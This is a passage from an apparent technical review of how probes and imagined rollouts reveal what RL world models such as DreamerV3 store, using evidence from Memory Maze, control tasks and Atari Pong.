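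A constant guess scores over 80% in the small maze because relatively few tiles differ between layouts. Out of 81 tiles, it gets about 16 wrong, the no-memory probe 13, the standard RSSM 9 and TBTT 5. A probe can therefore recover most of the small maze's layout from the latent state, including parts the agent can no longer see.

In the large maze, the constant guess gets about 49 of the 225 tiles wrong, the RSSM with TBTT gets 44 wrong, and the supervised model gets about 26 wrong. Some of the supervised model's errors may be in places the agent had not reached, since the recordings of the large maze are no longer than those of the small one. But its lower error shows that a recurrent network can retain much more of the layout than the RSSM did. The RSSM probably had enough space to store the layout, since a 15 by 15 floor plan takes at most 225 bits and its $h$ has 2,048 continuous values.

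The object scores combine visible and hidden objects, so the evidence about hidden ones is the improvement over the no-memory probe. If one unit is one tile, which fits the size of the constant guess's errors, the RSSM with TBTT typically misplaces an object by about 2.5 tiles in the small maze, compared with 4.1 for the no-memory probe. In the large maze, the figures are 5.8 and 7.5. The latent state therefore retains some information about hidden objects even where it retains almost none about the walls, although an agent wouldn't find the right room very reliably with an error of nearly six tiles.

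### How much of the map is the probe's work

A probe with four hidden layers can do a lot of computation itself, so Pasukonis and colleagues tested how the number of layers affected accuracy on the small maze's walls. A linear probe did poorly. Accuracy rose with more layers up to four, and further layers added little.

A linear probe would fail to recover the walls even if the latent state held a linearly encoded map centred on the agent, so its failure doesn't show that the RSSM stores the floor plan nonlinearly. The wall labels use the maze's own grid, while the images show everything from the agent's viewpoint and don't reveal its coordinates on that grid. The probe therefore needs the agent's position and heading to rotate and shift the map into line with the grid. A linear probe can't do this because it only adds a contribution from these inputs to one from the latent state, and can't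 use them to change how it reads the state. The object labels are already relative to the agent and would have made a fairer test of linearity, but the published comparison of probe depths covers only walls.

The 94% is not evidence that the RSSM can locate the agent on the grid, because the probe received the agent's location as an extra input. But the no-memory probe also received this input, so the ten-point difference between them must come from what the latent state retains.

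The most useful control was a four-layer probe on an untrained RSSM. It scored only slightly above the constant guess of 80.8%. This probe had the same capacity and position input, so neither can explain the 94%. The information has to persist through hundreds of recurrent updates, and random weights evidently don't preserve it in a form the probe can use. Memorised layouts can't explain the result either, since the evaluation mazes were new to the probe.

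These results show that training made the RSSM retain enough information to reconstruct most of a small maze, but not that its latent state contains a map. The trained RSSM might instead keep a rough record of recent turns and views, from which the probe reconstructs a floor plan. The untrained control can't distinguish these possibilities, because an untrained RSSM would presumably lack both a map and a usable record.

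Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, described this problem in work on language models. Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang preferred to think of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. To measure the skill, they proposed control tasks with random labels, such as a random part of speech for each distinct word, which a probe can learn only by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives their measure in the same form:

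$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it seem the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. For instance, a representation that identifies each word gives the probe what it needs to look up that word's random tag. For Memory Maze, this control would add little. Unlike words, mazes don't recur in the test data, so a probe that had memorised a random floor plan for every training maze would gain nothing on new ones. Random labels also don't measure how much the probe computes, which is the open question for Memory Maze.

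Restricting a probe helps show how a model stores information. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) compared a restricted probe with a large one on FloWM, a world model whose memory is a grid of floor cells around the agent. Coloured blocks slide around a room, and after 70 frames the model has to track them for another 70 steps from the agent's actions alone. The restricted probe was a linear map of 1,282 parameters that read a single cell, so it could find a block only if the memory stored it in the right place. The large probe was a convolutional network that read the whole grid and had about 7 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. Both probes found about 96% of blocks within the camera's field of view. Outside it, the single-cell probe found 66% and the large one 89%. The 23-point gap represents information that was in the memory but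 that a linear probe could not read from the block's own cell. The RSSM has no cells, so this test can't be applied to it directly, but a linear probe for agent-centred object positions would be a similar test.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the control. In the Atari game *Breakout*, a linear probe on IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an $R^2$ of 0.9994. The score on raw pixels was 0.9989, so the high score on IRIS owes almost nothing to training. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe scored 0.85 on IRIS and −1.31 on raw pixels. The ball is visible in the pixels, but a linear probe couldn't find it there, so IRIS made the ball easier to extract. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about −0.5, well below the zero of a constant guess, because they fit noise in their training data that didn't carry over to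 new data.

### What happens when the probe trains the agent

Pasukonis and colleagues also let Dreamer agents play the game, and in one version they added the object probe's loss to the world model's training, so that its gradients trained the RSSM to keep the objects' positions. After 100 million steps, agents trained with this loss found an average of 44.5 targets per episode in the 11 by 11 maze, compared with 31.4 without it. A human player found about the same number, 44.3. The added loss also raised the average from 21.4 to 37.3 in the 13 by 13 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the largest maze. The smallest maze left little room for improvement, because the ordinary agent with TBTT already found 33.2 targets and an oracle that always took the shortest path found 34.8.

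Both versions had the same architecture, so the RSSM could remember more about the objects than the ordinary training losses had taught it to, and the actor could use the extra information. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it connects the information to behaviour. As the researchers say, the comparison between the agents isn't fair, since one of them trained on labels that an agent wouldn't normally have.

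IMPALA, an agent without a world model, found 27.5 targets in the 13 by 13 maze and 17.7 in the largest, well ahead of the ordinary Dreamer agent. Pasukonis and colleagues speculated that IMPALA's training leads it to keep only what helps with the task, whereas Dreamer's world model is trained to store as much as possible about the environment, which may shorten Dreamer's memory. If so, the reconstruction loss would be making the agent lose information it needs.

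The probe-loss experiment is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't test it, because it added a loss that rewards remembering objects while keeping the reconstruction loss, which rewards storing visual detail. Lowering the weight of the reconstruction loss and running the map probes again would test the conjecture more directly. The length of the training sequences could also explain the result. Even with TBTT, gradients stop after 48 steps, so the reconstruction loss gives no direct credit for storing an object that will reappear 300 steps later, whereas the probe loss penalizes errors in every object's position at every step.

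Agents trained on reward alone can have selective memories. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. A separate network could draw a map of the open floor from a trained agent's memory. The map's overlap with the true one, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for an untrained agent moved along the same path. The agent's past positions were harder to decode for detours than for the rest of the route. A second agent that started with the first one's memory skipped those detours and took shortcuts.

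The drawing network also added walls of its own, often placing one parallel to a wall the agent had walked along, because houses have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because these agents could navigate more easily by sight. Training on reward alone may therefore make memory more selective without producing a map.

### A null result from Crafter

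Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa reached a much more negative conclusion about DreamerV3 in *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*. Their four-page study was a project for a course on world models at the University of Tokyo, and it reports no repeated runs or untrained control. They trained DreamerV3 on Crafter for 16 million steps, collected 9,712 latent states and trained linear and nonlinear probes on them to predict the agent's coordinates and the time elapsed in the episode.

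For the coordinates, $R^2$ was between −0.005 and 0 when the probes read $h$, and between 0.22 and 0.24 when they read $z$. For elapsed time, it was close to 0 with either input. Nonaka and colleagues concluded that the world model fails to store useful representations of space and time, and that $z$ does better than $h$. Because $h$ carries the past in this architecture, one would expect the opposite ranking, which is what Vakalis found.

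This is probably because of how they collected the states. They describe passing "randomly sampled image vectors", taken 100 steps apart, through the model. If each image went in by itself with an empty starting state, $h$ had no history to summarise. It would have been the same every time, because $h_t$ doesn't depend on the current image. A probe with a constant input can only predict the mean, which gives an $R^2$ of zero or slightly less.

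The size of the scores supports this reading. A nonlinear probe with thousands of varied but uninformative inputs would usually overfit and score well below zero, as Zhang's shuffled probes did, but here the scores stayed within 0.005 of zero. Under this reading, $z$ would still reflect the current image, and scenery can hint at a location. Elapsed time is hard to tell from a single image, though a state with a history could keep count of it. The study doesn't describe the procedure in enough detail to be sure, but its result for $h$ probably isn't evidence about DreamerV3's memory.

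In Nonaka and colleagues' tables, the nonlinear probe scores slightly lower than the linear probe on position. But they also suggest that $h$ holds spatial information in a nonlinear form, on the grounds that the nonlinear probe improved the scores. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran DreamerV3 through whole episodes of simple physics tasks and recovered positions with little trouble. Repeating the Crafter experiment with whole episodes, some of them held out for testing, would take little effort and show whether $h$ tracks the agent's position.

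### Later models, and memory outside h

*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) repeated the Memory Maze probes on an RSSM based on DreamerV3 and trained with TBTT. Wall accuracy was 95.0% in the small maze and 81.7% in the large one, and object errors were 5.4 and 32.6. All four results are slightly better than DreamerV2's, but most of the large maze still can't be read from the latent state.

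Their other results suggest that a probe can underestimate a model's memory if it reads the wrong part of the latent state. Deng and colleagues built S4WM, which replaces the RSSM's recurrent network with a structured state-space model, a network designed for very long sequences. In separate tests, S4WM was much better than the RSSM at imagining up to 500 steps of a route through rooms it had already seen, yet the map probe scored only 88.4% on it. They suspected that they had probed the wrong numbers, because S4WM's output $h$ seems to contain mostly local information, while a separate hidden state carries the past forward. That state was typically 64 times the size of $h$, too large to probe in practice, so they switched to S5WM, a related design with a smaller hidden state. Probing this state gave 98.3% on the small maze's walls and an object error of 1.8. The switch changed the network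 as well as the probe's input, so it doesn't prove their suspicion, but it does make S4WM's low score a poor measure of its memory. On the large maze's walls, even S5WM reached only 81.8%.

*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) reports the same division between output and hidden state in the behaviour of R2I, a DreamerV3 agent with a state-space memory. In tasks that depend heavily on memory, R2I's policy could fail to learn when it received $z$ and the output $h$, but learned when it received $z$ and the hidden state. The RSSM is simpler to inspect because it passes only $h$ and $z$ from one step to the next, so a probe that reads both has access to everything the model carries forward.

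More recent work on Memory Maze evaluates memory mainly through game scores and imagined rollouts. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 with TBTT finds 32.7 targets in the smallest maze and 6.0 in the largest, close to DreamerV2's scores four years earlier. In the largest maze, R2I finds 42.0 after four times as much training, and a human finds 67.7. The paper also shows an imagined rollout in which the agent returns to its starting place and DreamerV3 predicts a scene that doesn't match what was there. A decoded video can therefore reveal a memory failure if the actions lead back to a place the agent has already seen.

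*On Memory* (2025) systematically tests this idea. It compares rollouts of 10, 20 and 50 steps with the real sequences, both as images and as latent states. It also decodes each predicted state into an image, encodes that image again and measures the error of the result. This step detects models whose latent states have become so uniform that they are easy to predict but no longer hold much information about the scene.

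Image comparisons can still rank agents' memories wrongly. In the largest maze, Burchi and colleagues compared 64 predicted frames with the real ones using PSNR, a score based on squared pixel error in which higher is better. DreamerV3 scored 25.0 and R2I 21.1, although at that stage of training R2I was finding 20.3 targets per episode and DreamerV3 6.0. Walls and floor fill most of a maze image, and a model can draw them well without remembering which room contains the red object. The clips may also have differed in difficulty if each agent recorded its own.

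Burchi and colleagues improve the agent's memory by continuing to train the world model during the test episode, on what the agent has just seen. They keep the encoder and decoder fixed, since updating them too makes no real difference to the score. This method raises DreamerV3's score in the 13 by 13 maze from 22.1 to 32.5, and raises the score of the longer-trained R2I in the largest maze from 42.0 to 54.1. Part of the agent's information about the current maze is then stored in the weights of the sequence model and the dynamics predictor. A probe that reads only $h$ and $z$ could miss this information, and a probe fitted before the episode would be applied to states from a network that has since changed.

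## Reading positions and velocities in simple physics tasks

A cart with a pole hinged to it is a basic test for a world model, because a handful of numbers describe it completely and a simulator can compute what it does next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used this task and two similar ones to examine DreamerV3 and two other world models. Their probes recovered positions almost perfectly from the latent states, and velocities less well. But imagined rollouts soon diverged from what really happened, even in agents that had mastered the task.

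### A definition of faithfulness

Let $s$ be the physical state, which for the cart and pole means the cart's position, the pole's angle and both velocities. The true physics $F$ turns $s$ into $F(s, a)$ when the agent takes action $a$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the world model infers when the environment is in state $s$, and let $\hat{F}$ be the model's one-step prediction in latent space. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is that, for every state and action,

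$$\hat{F}(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))$$

In a faithful model, the next latent state predicted from an encoding of the present (left side) always matches the encoding of the state that the physics produces one step later (right side).

The second condition is that no two physical states share a latent state:

$$r(s) = r(s') \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

This rules out the trivial solution of giving every state the same latent.

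The second condition requires more than a single task may need. An agent that only has to balance a pole could ignore anything that doesn't affect its balance, but the researchers want a model that could be used for any task in the same environment. This standard is harsh for TD-MPC2, one of the other two models, which learns from rewards and doesn't reconstruct its input. It suits DreamerV3 better, because DreamerV3's reconstruction loss covers the whole image whatever the reward.

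The definition also does not fit a recurrent model exactly. It treats the latent state as a function of the present physical state, but DreamerV3's $h$ summarises the past. Two episodes that reach the same position and speed by different routes will usually have different latent states, so the model strictly fails the definition even if all its predictions are correct.

### Why a probe can miss bad dynamics

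Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how far a model falls short of the first condition. The researchers start an imagined rollout at the beginning of each test episode, feed it the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state after $H$ steps with the one inferred from the images that really followed. If $\ell_{i,H}$ is the inferred latent state in episode $i$, $\hat{\ell}_{i,H}$ the predicted one and $\bar{\ell}_H$ the average over episodes, their formula simplifies to

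$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \ell_{i,H} - \hat{\ell}_{i,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \ell_{i,H} - \bar{\ell}_H \rVert^2}$$

This score is calculated like a probe's $R^2$, but it compares two latent states instead of a physical quantity and its estimate. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon. The calculation needs no labels, so it would work on a real robot.

To show what LRC adds, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set up a cart-and-pole task with no learned world model. A planner tried 50 random action sequences in the true simulator, took the first action of the best one, and then planned again. They then degraded this setup with noise in three ways, at 15 levels each.

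In the first, the planner had the true state but its simulator made random errors. Linear and nonlinear probes still scored an $R^2$ of 1, while LRC and the reward fell together. The second used the same faulty simulator and added the invertible scrambling that only nonlinear probes can undo. Nonlinear probes still scored 1, and the reward again followed LRC. In the third, the simulator was exact and the noise was in the encoder. LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grew over the rollout, but probe scores stayed high and the reward could too.

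The first two cases show why a probe alone can't establish that a model's dynamics are accurate. The probe uses latent states that the encoder produced from real observations, so the part of the model that predicts the future never runs. The third case shows that a low LRC score may come from the encoder rather than the dynamics, and that it doesn't necessarily hurt an agent that gets a fresh observation at every step.

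A probe can test the dynamics when applied to imagined latent states instead of encoded ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also did this, fitting probes on encoded states, freezing them, and using them to read angles and speeds from imagined CartPole rollouts. With image input, all three models' predictions diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps (0.6 seconds).

### Three models on three tasks

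The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pole upright and hold it there. In CartPole, the agent does the same by moving a cart. In Reacher, the agent has to move the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Reacher requires less knowledge of physics from a model, because an arm at rest stays where it is when the agent does nothing, whereas a pendulum keeps swinging.

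The third model, besides DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, was LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns only to predict its own next latent state, without reconstruction or rewards. The researchers trained four copies of each model, with different random seeds, for each task and each kind of input: images or the true physical state, including velocities. Training on the true state shows how well each model learns the dynamics when it doesn't have to extract the state from pixels.

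For testing, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, using random actions that changed smoothly over time, with occasional bursts of force. Each probe was a nonlinear network that predicted one physical quantity from the latent state. They divided its average absolute error by that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so a score of 100% means the probe did no better than the control, and 0% means it predicted the quantity perfectly.

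The control's input was the true physical state, which is only a few numbers, while a DreamerV3 probe reads 1,536. The control therefore gives a good idea of the error to expect without any knowledge of the present state, but it doesn't measure how much a large probe can extract from a large input.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks because a model that fails on them is unlikely to capture more complicated physics, although success would be weak evidence about harder environments. They present the failures as counterexamples to the assumption that good control requires an accurate model, and don't claim that every latent world model shares them. All three tasks are deterministic, and the results leave open what would happen in environments with chance events, hidden objects or many more moving parts.

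### Positions, velocities and the missing motion

Position errors were between 0% and 7% of the control in most conditions and differed little between models trained on images and models trained on true states. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were consistently and clearly higher for the image-trained models. Errors in the decoded CartPole predictions were largest at high speeds.

The likely reason is that a still image doesn't show motion. A pole leaning ten degrees to the left looks the same whether it is falling or swinging back up. *PVEs* (2017), an earlier method for robots, so read a position from each image and computed velocity from the difference between successive positions. That calculation magnifies errors. If each position has an independent error of about a millimetre and the frames are 0.02 seconds apart, the velocity will be off by about 7 centimetres per second,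 and after 0.6 seconds the predicted position will be off by about 4 centimetres. Using more frames reduces the error but makes the estimate lag behind the motion.

DreamerV3's encoder receives one image at a time, so information about velocity has to reach the latent state through $h$. TD-MPC2 and LeWM receive three frames at once. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input to one frame, the velocity errors of both models rose to about 130% of the control. DreamerV3's error on CartPole was 9.51%, so its recurrent state must carry a good deal of information about motion.

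The researchers then retrained the image-trained models from scratch, giving the encoder the true velocities of the cart and pole as an extra input. During a rollout, the models received no further velocities and had to predict the rest. The table gives the CartPole results.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error (share of control) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.28% |
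| DreamerV3, images | 63.8% | 9.51% |
| DreamerV3, images and velocities | 37.9% | 8.06% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.18% |
| TD-MPC2, three images | 29.6% | 11.45% |
| TD-MPC2, three images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.90% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 0.73% |
| LeWM, three images | 96.7% | 10.16% |
| LeWM, three images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.29% |

Even with the true state as input, DreamerV3's LRC fell to 81.9% after 30 steps, although its average reward was 871 out of a possible 1,000. With images as input, its LRC fell to 63.8% after only 10 steps, fewer than the 16 imagined steps its actor trains on.

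Adding velocities improved TD-MPC2 greatly and brought LeWM close to perfect. DreamerV3's LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9% and its reward also fell, although Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that adding velocities had no effect on the model. They suggest that a mismatch may be part of the cause, since the posterior receives the velocity and the prior does not. But the prior doesn't receive the image either, and the KL terms train it to predict what the posterior contains.

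The probe result suggests a different explanation, that the training loss does not require the latent state to keep precise velocities. Giving the encoder the exact velocities lowered DreamerV3's velocity error only from 9.51% to 8.06%, so most of that precision never reached the latent state. The decoder can draw the current frame without information about how fast anything is moving, and the description of the experiment mentions no added loss for reproducing the velocities. When DreamerV3 was trained on the true state, its reconstruction loss covered the velocities directly, and the error was only 2.28%. An easy test would be to add the two velocities to what the decoder must reconstruct. If the error then fell to about 2%, the problem would be the loss and not the RSSM's ability to store a velocity.

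Expressing these errors as percentages of a control can make them look larger than they are. If the errors and the velocities have similarly shaped distributions, an error of 9.51% corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.99, and the worst velocity error, 22%, to about 0.95. Either would count as a success in most probing studies. Small velocity errors still matter here because they accumulate over a rollout.

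### The same information in harder coordinates

Missing velocities don't explain the whole gap between images and true states. Even with velocities added, TD-MPC2's LRC was 80.8%, compared with 97.4% for the version trained on true states. Images also encode the state awkwardly, because pixels change in a complicated way as the pole turns.

To isolate this second difficulty, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with CartPole's five state variables, including velocities, passed through up to three layers of the same invertible scrambling. They trained all three models on these inputs but focused on LeWM, because its training objective is closest to their definition of faithfulness.

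LeWM's LRC and reward both declined with more layers of scrambling. It solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. Position errors were only about 0.5% of the control with one layer and a little over 1.5% with two, so a probe can recover positions almost perfectly from a model that is no longer good enough for planning. LeWM has no learned policy and chooses actions by planning, so it needs accurate rollouts, while DreamerV3's actor needs only the current latent state.

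This difference also helps explain how DreamerV3 can earn high rewards despite poor rollouts. Each new image corrects its latent state before the next action, so prediction errors don't build up over 30 steps while the agent is acting. Bad predictions can still harm training, because the actor learns from imagined states.

### Whether LRC is fair to Dreamer

Because the program samples $\hat{z}_t$ at every step, a single DreamerV3 rollout would look bad even if the prior were well calibrated. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore averaged 500 rollouts from the same start, representing each $z$ by its class probabilities instead of the sampled classes. This choice is reasonable, and it favours DreamerV3 because an average minimises squared error. Suppose the prior gives two classes equal probability and the encoder then assigns probability 1 to one of them. The averaged prediction has a squared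 error of 0.5, while a single sample has an error of either 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages to 1.

Even with averaging, the error between categorical codes doesn't reflect how far apart the physical states are. If one class stands for a pole at 10 degrees and another for a pole at 11, confidently predicting the wrong one gives a squared error of 2, the same as if the angles differed by 90 degrees. LRC can therefore penalise DreamerV3 heavily for predictions that are physically almost right. In a continuous latent space, a small physical error usually produces a small latent error.

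The score also depends on the scale of the latent numbers, which is arbitrary. A model with two latent numbers of equal variance, one predicted with an $R^2$ of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, has an LRC of 50%. If the second number were three times as large and the rest of the network adjusted to match, the model would behave the same, but its LRC would be 18%. This makes comparisons between different architectures weak.

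The results in the table suggest that some of this matters in practice. With images, DreamerV3 and LeWM had nearly the same velocity error, 9.51% and 10.16%, but LRC scores of 63.8% and 96.7%. How well a probe can read velocity from the encoded state doesn't explain that gap.

Because of the free-bits threshold, DreamerV3 is also never trained to reach the exact agreement that LRC measures. But removing the threshold may not produce that agreement. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained DreamerV3's world model on pendulum videos with free bits set to zero, and the divergence between prior and posterior still settled at about 1.8 nats. Even for a frictionless, undriven pendulum, the encoder kept putting information into $z$ that the prior had not predicted.

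The test episodes also make the comparison between DreamerV3 and LeWM unfair to DreamerV3. They came from a random policy that throws the pole around, whereas DreamerV3 learned from its own experience, and a competent agent keeps the pole upright most of the time. LeWM trained on 1,000 episodes from that same random policy and 1,000 from an expert, so the test data was far more familiar to it. Comparing the DreamerV3 versions trained on images and on true states is safer because both learned from their own experience.

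LRC can depend heavily on whether the training data resembles the test episodes. In *world2vec*, a follow-up from the same group, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM on two sets of random-action recordings of Reacher. The version trained on recordings like the test episodes had an LRC of 95.2% after one second, while the other version had an LRC of 0.0%.

A model whose latent states have collapsed can get a high LRC, so Schmidt and colleagues added a second score, which measures how often the predicted latent state is closer to the correct future observation than to any of 512 others. Averaged over the three tasks, with images as input and one second of prediction, this happened 52.7% of the time for DreamerV3, 12.1% for TD-MPC2 and 1.7% for LeWM. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time. DreamerV3 also had the highest LRC, at 52.3%, but it was well behind LeWM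 on CartPole after 10 steps. The horizon, the tasks and LeWM's training data all differ between these comparisons, so neither ranking is strong evidence about the architectures in general. But the retrieval score shows that DreamerV3's predictions one second ahead contain a lot of specific information about what will happen.

### Errors in physical terms

Two other studies avoid comparing latent states with each other. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, measured an RSSM's errors in body positions on CartPole and three other control tasks. They trained an extra decoder, together with the world model, to output the physical state. Then they had the trained actor choose actions in 50-step imagined rollouts, ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. They tested both Gaussian and categorical versions of $z$.

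Position errors grew over the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. The actions here came from the agent's own actor, so a random test policy can't be the whole reason for DreamerV3's poor rollouts. From unfamiliar starts, the imagined rollouts also tended to drift towards regions of latent space that were common in training, whether or not the real system went there. As they drifted, the disagreement among several predictors, a common measure of uncertainty, fell to normal levels, but the position errors remained. A rollout can therefore get a low uncertainty score because it has returned to familiar regions, even when its positions are wrong. Berger and colleagues treat the drift as an observation rather than a firm finding because they identified it by inspecting two-dimensional plots.

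Bao looked for a quantity that combines position and velocity. A frictionless pendulum keeps its energy constant, and in this simulator the energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{6}\dot{\theta}^2 + 5\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $\dot{\theta}$ the angular velocity. Instead of fitting a probe to known energies, Bao searched the recurrent state for a polynomial that stayed constant within each video but differed between videos, using no physical labels. In three trained models, the quantity that turned up had a correlation of between 0.967 and 0.975 with the true energy. In models trained on a pendulum with friction, where energy isn't conserved, the search found nothing comparable.

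Six untrained models gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908. Random weights can evidently preserve enough of the last few frames for energy to be readable, although they couldn't preserve a maze's floor plan over hundreds of steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had no untrained control, so some of the velocity information they found may come from using a recurrent network rather than from training it.

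In Bao's trained models, the energy-like quantity stayed almost constant while the model received real frames, but drifted when it predicted without them. Pushing the latent state back towards its starting energy at every step reduced the pixel error of 50-step rollouts by 2.9% to 3.5%. Random corrections of the same kind usually made the error much worse, though in one of the three models a few of them worked better than the energy correction. The energy correction helped only slightly, so energy drift accounts for little of the error, but the drift is a clear example of a model encoding a physical law and then breaking it when predicting.

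Evidence on the other models also suggests that poor rollouts aren't specific to LRC. *Recovered or Memorized?* converted TD-MPC2's pendulum rollouts back into observations before scoring them. After 10 steps, the rollouts were significantly better than the best memorising baseline in six of seven training setups, but after 25 steps they weren't significantly better in any setup than assuming that the pendulum hadn't moved.

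Accurate prediction from images is still possible. Schmidt and colleagues built a model with about 300,000 parameters, compared with 17 million for their DreamerV3, that reads three 64 by 64 frames and predicts the change in the latent state rather than the next state itself. They trained it on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, and its LRC after one second averaged 96% to 98% over the same three tasks. The length of the training rollouts made a large difference. In one version, going from 1 step to 20 raised the CartPole score from 0.0% to 86.4%. DreamerV3's KL terms only compare predictions one step ahead, so longer training rollouts might help it too, although the new model had the advantage of training on the same kind of random actions as in the test. The new model also couldn't swing up the CartPole pole from images, earning at most 232 points compared with DreamerV3's 899.

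## Atari Pong: decoded frames in which the ball disappears

Pong is a hard test for a world model trained on pixels because the game depends on the ball, one of the smallest things on the screen. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on the game, froze their world models and tested them separately from the agents. The ball could disappear from DreamerV3's decoded frames during play. A new policy trained entirely inside the frozen model lost almost every point when it played the real game.

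A Pong agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer-controlled opponent. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so the return for a game ranges from −21 to 21. The agents trained under the rules of Atari100K, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. They were DreamerV3; STORM and TWISTER, which predict latent states with transformers; Simulus, which predicts images as sequences of discrete tokens; and DIAMOND, which generates frames with a diffusion model.

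### Watching while an outside policy plays

In the first test, an outside policy chooses an action based on a decoded frame, the world model predicts what follows, and the decoder produces the next frame for the policy. This loop runs for 512 steps, about 34 seconds of play. An error in one frame can therefore change the next action, unlike in the DreamerV3 videos of mazes and robots, where the actions came from a recording. The outside policy was trained on the real game with PPO, a standard method that uses no world model, and had no connection with the five agents.

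All five models made visible errors. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND. In TWISTER the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways, in Simulus the ball reversed direction for no reason, and in STORM the game did not respond properly to the actions. Lu and colleagues chose these as representative examples and say the same failure can occur in several models. They judged the rollouts by eye and do not report how often each failure happened.

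When the agents' own policies chose the actions, the rollouts looked consistent. An agent and its world model learn from the same experience, so the agent's policy mostly leads to situations that are common in the model's training data. A clip made with that policy shows whether the model is accurate in those situations. It reveals little about what the model would predict if the agent's behaviour changed, which may be what the inspector wants to know. It is therefore worth running several policies, including some that play better or worse than the agent, and labelling each clip with the policy that produced it.

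If the decoder drew the ball in earlier frames, it is able to draw one, so when the ball disappears, either the latent state lost its position or the decoder failed on an unfamiliar state. Probes for the ball's position, which researchers have trained on IRIS and DIAMOND, could help distinguish these cases. The first error in such a rollout is the most informative, because once the ball is gone, the outside policy receives frames unlike any in real Pong, and its odd actions may cause further errors in the model's predictions.

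### Training a new policy inside the frozen model

For the second test, Lu and colleagues replaced each agent's policy with a new one trained from scratch inside the frozen world model, using the agent's own learning procedure. The new policy then played 20 games of real Pong. The researchers call this zero-shot because the policy gets no learning signal from the real game. In DreamerV3 the policy reads latent states as usual, so a poor decoder can't cause a poor result.

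| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model | Atari100K games where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

Lu and colleagues call this difference the agent–world-model gap. DreamerV3 has the smallest gap in Pong, but only because its original score was the lowest. Its new policy did no better than random play, which averages −20.7.

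The original DreamerV3 agent played poorly, scoring −5.5, but that is close to the published −4.0 for the same amount of experience. Dreamer agents master the game with far more experience, as DreamerV2 did when it scored 20 after 200 million steps. The frozen model therefore came from an early stage of learning, and one from a much longer run might perform better. A larger network isn't enough by itself, since DreamerV3's world model had 223 million parameters and the other four had at most about 41 million each.

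Each agent was also trained with only one seed, so the 20 games measure how much one policy's results vary, but not what a second training run would have produced. All five agents fell by at least 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in general, but the size of any one agent's gap is uncertain.

Results from the other Atari100K games strengthen the finding but complicate its explanation. For DreamerV3, the new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games, tied with it in *Freeway* and *Private Eye*, and beat it in *Krull*. The ties mean little, because neither policy scored in *Freeway* or got past the first small reward in *Private Eye*. The 540-point lead in *Krull* is smaller than the typical variation from one game to the next. In five of the 23 losses, the new policy scored below the benchmark's figure for random play. In four others (*Assault*, *Bank Heist*,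 *Breakout* and *Frostbite*), it kept more than half of the original agent's lead over random play.

The scores suggest that losing small objects isn't the only reason the models fail. *Boxing* shows two large figures, and DreamerV3's score there fell from 82.7 to −0.7. *Breakout* depends on a small ball, and the score fell only from 8.6 to 7.4, though a score of 8.6 left little room to fall.

### Why an agent can outplay its own model

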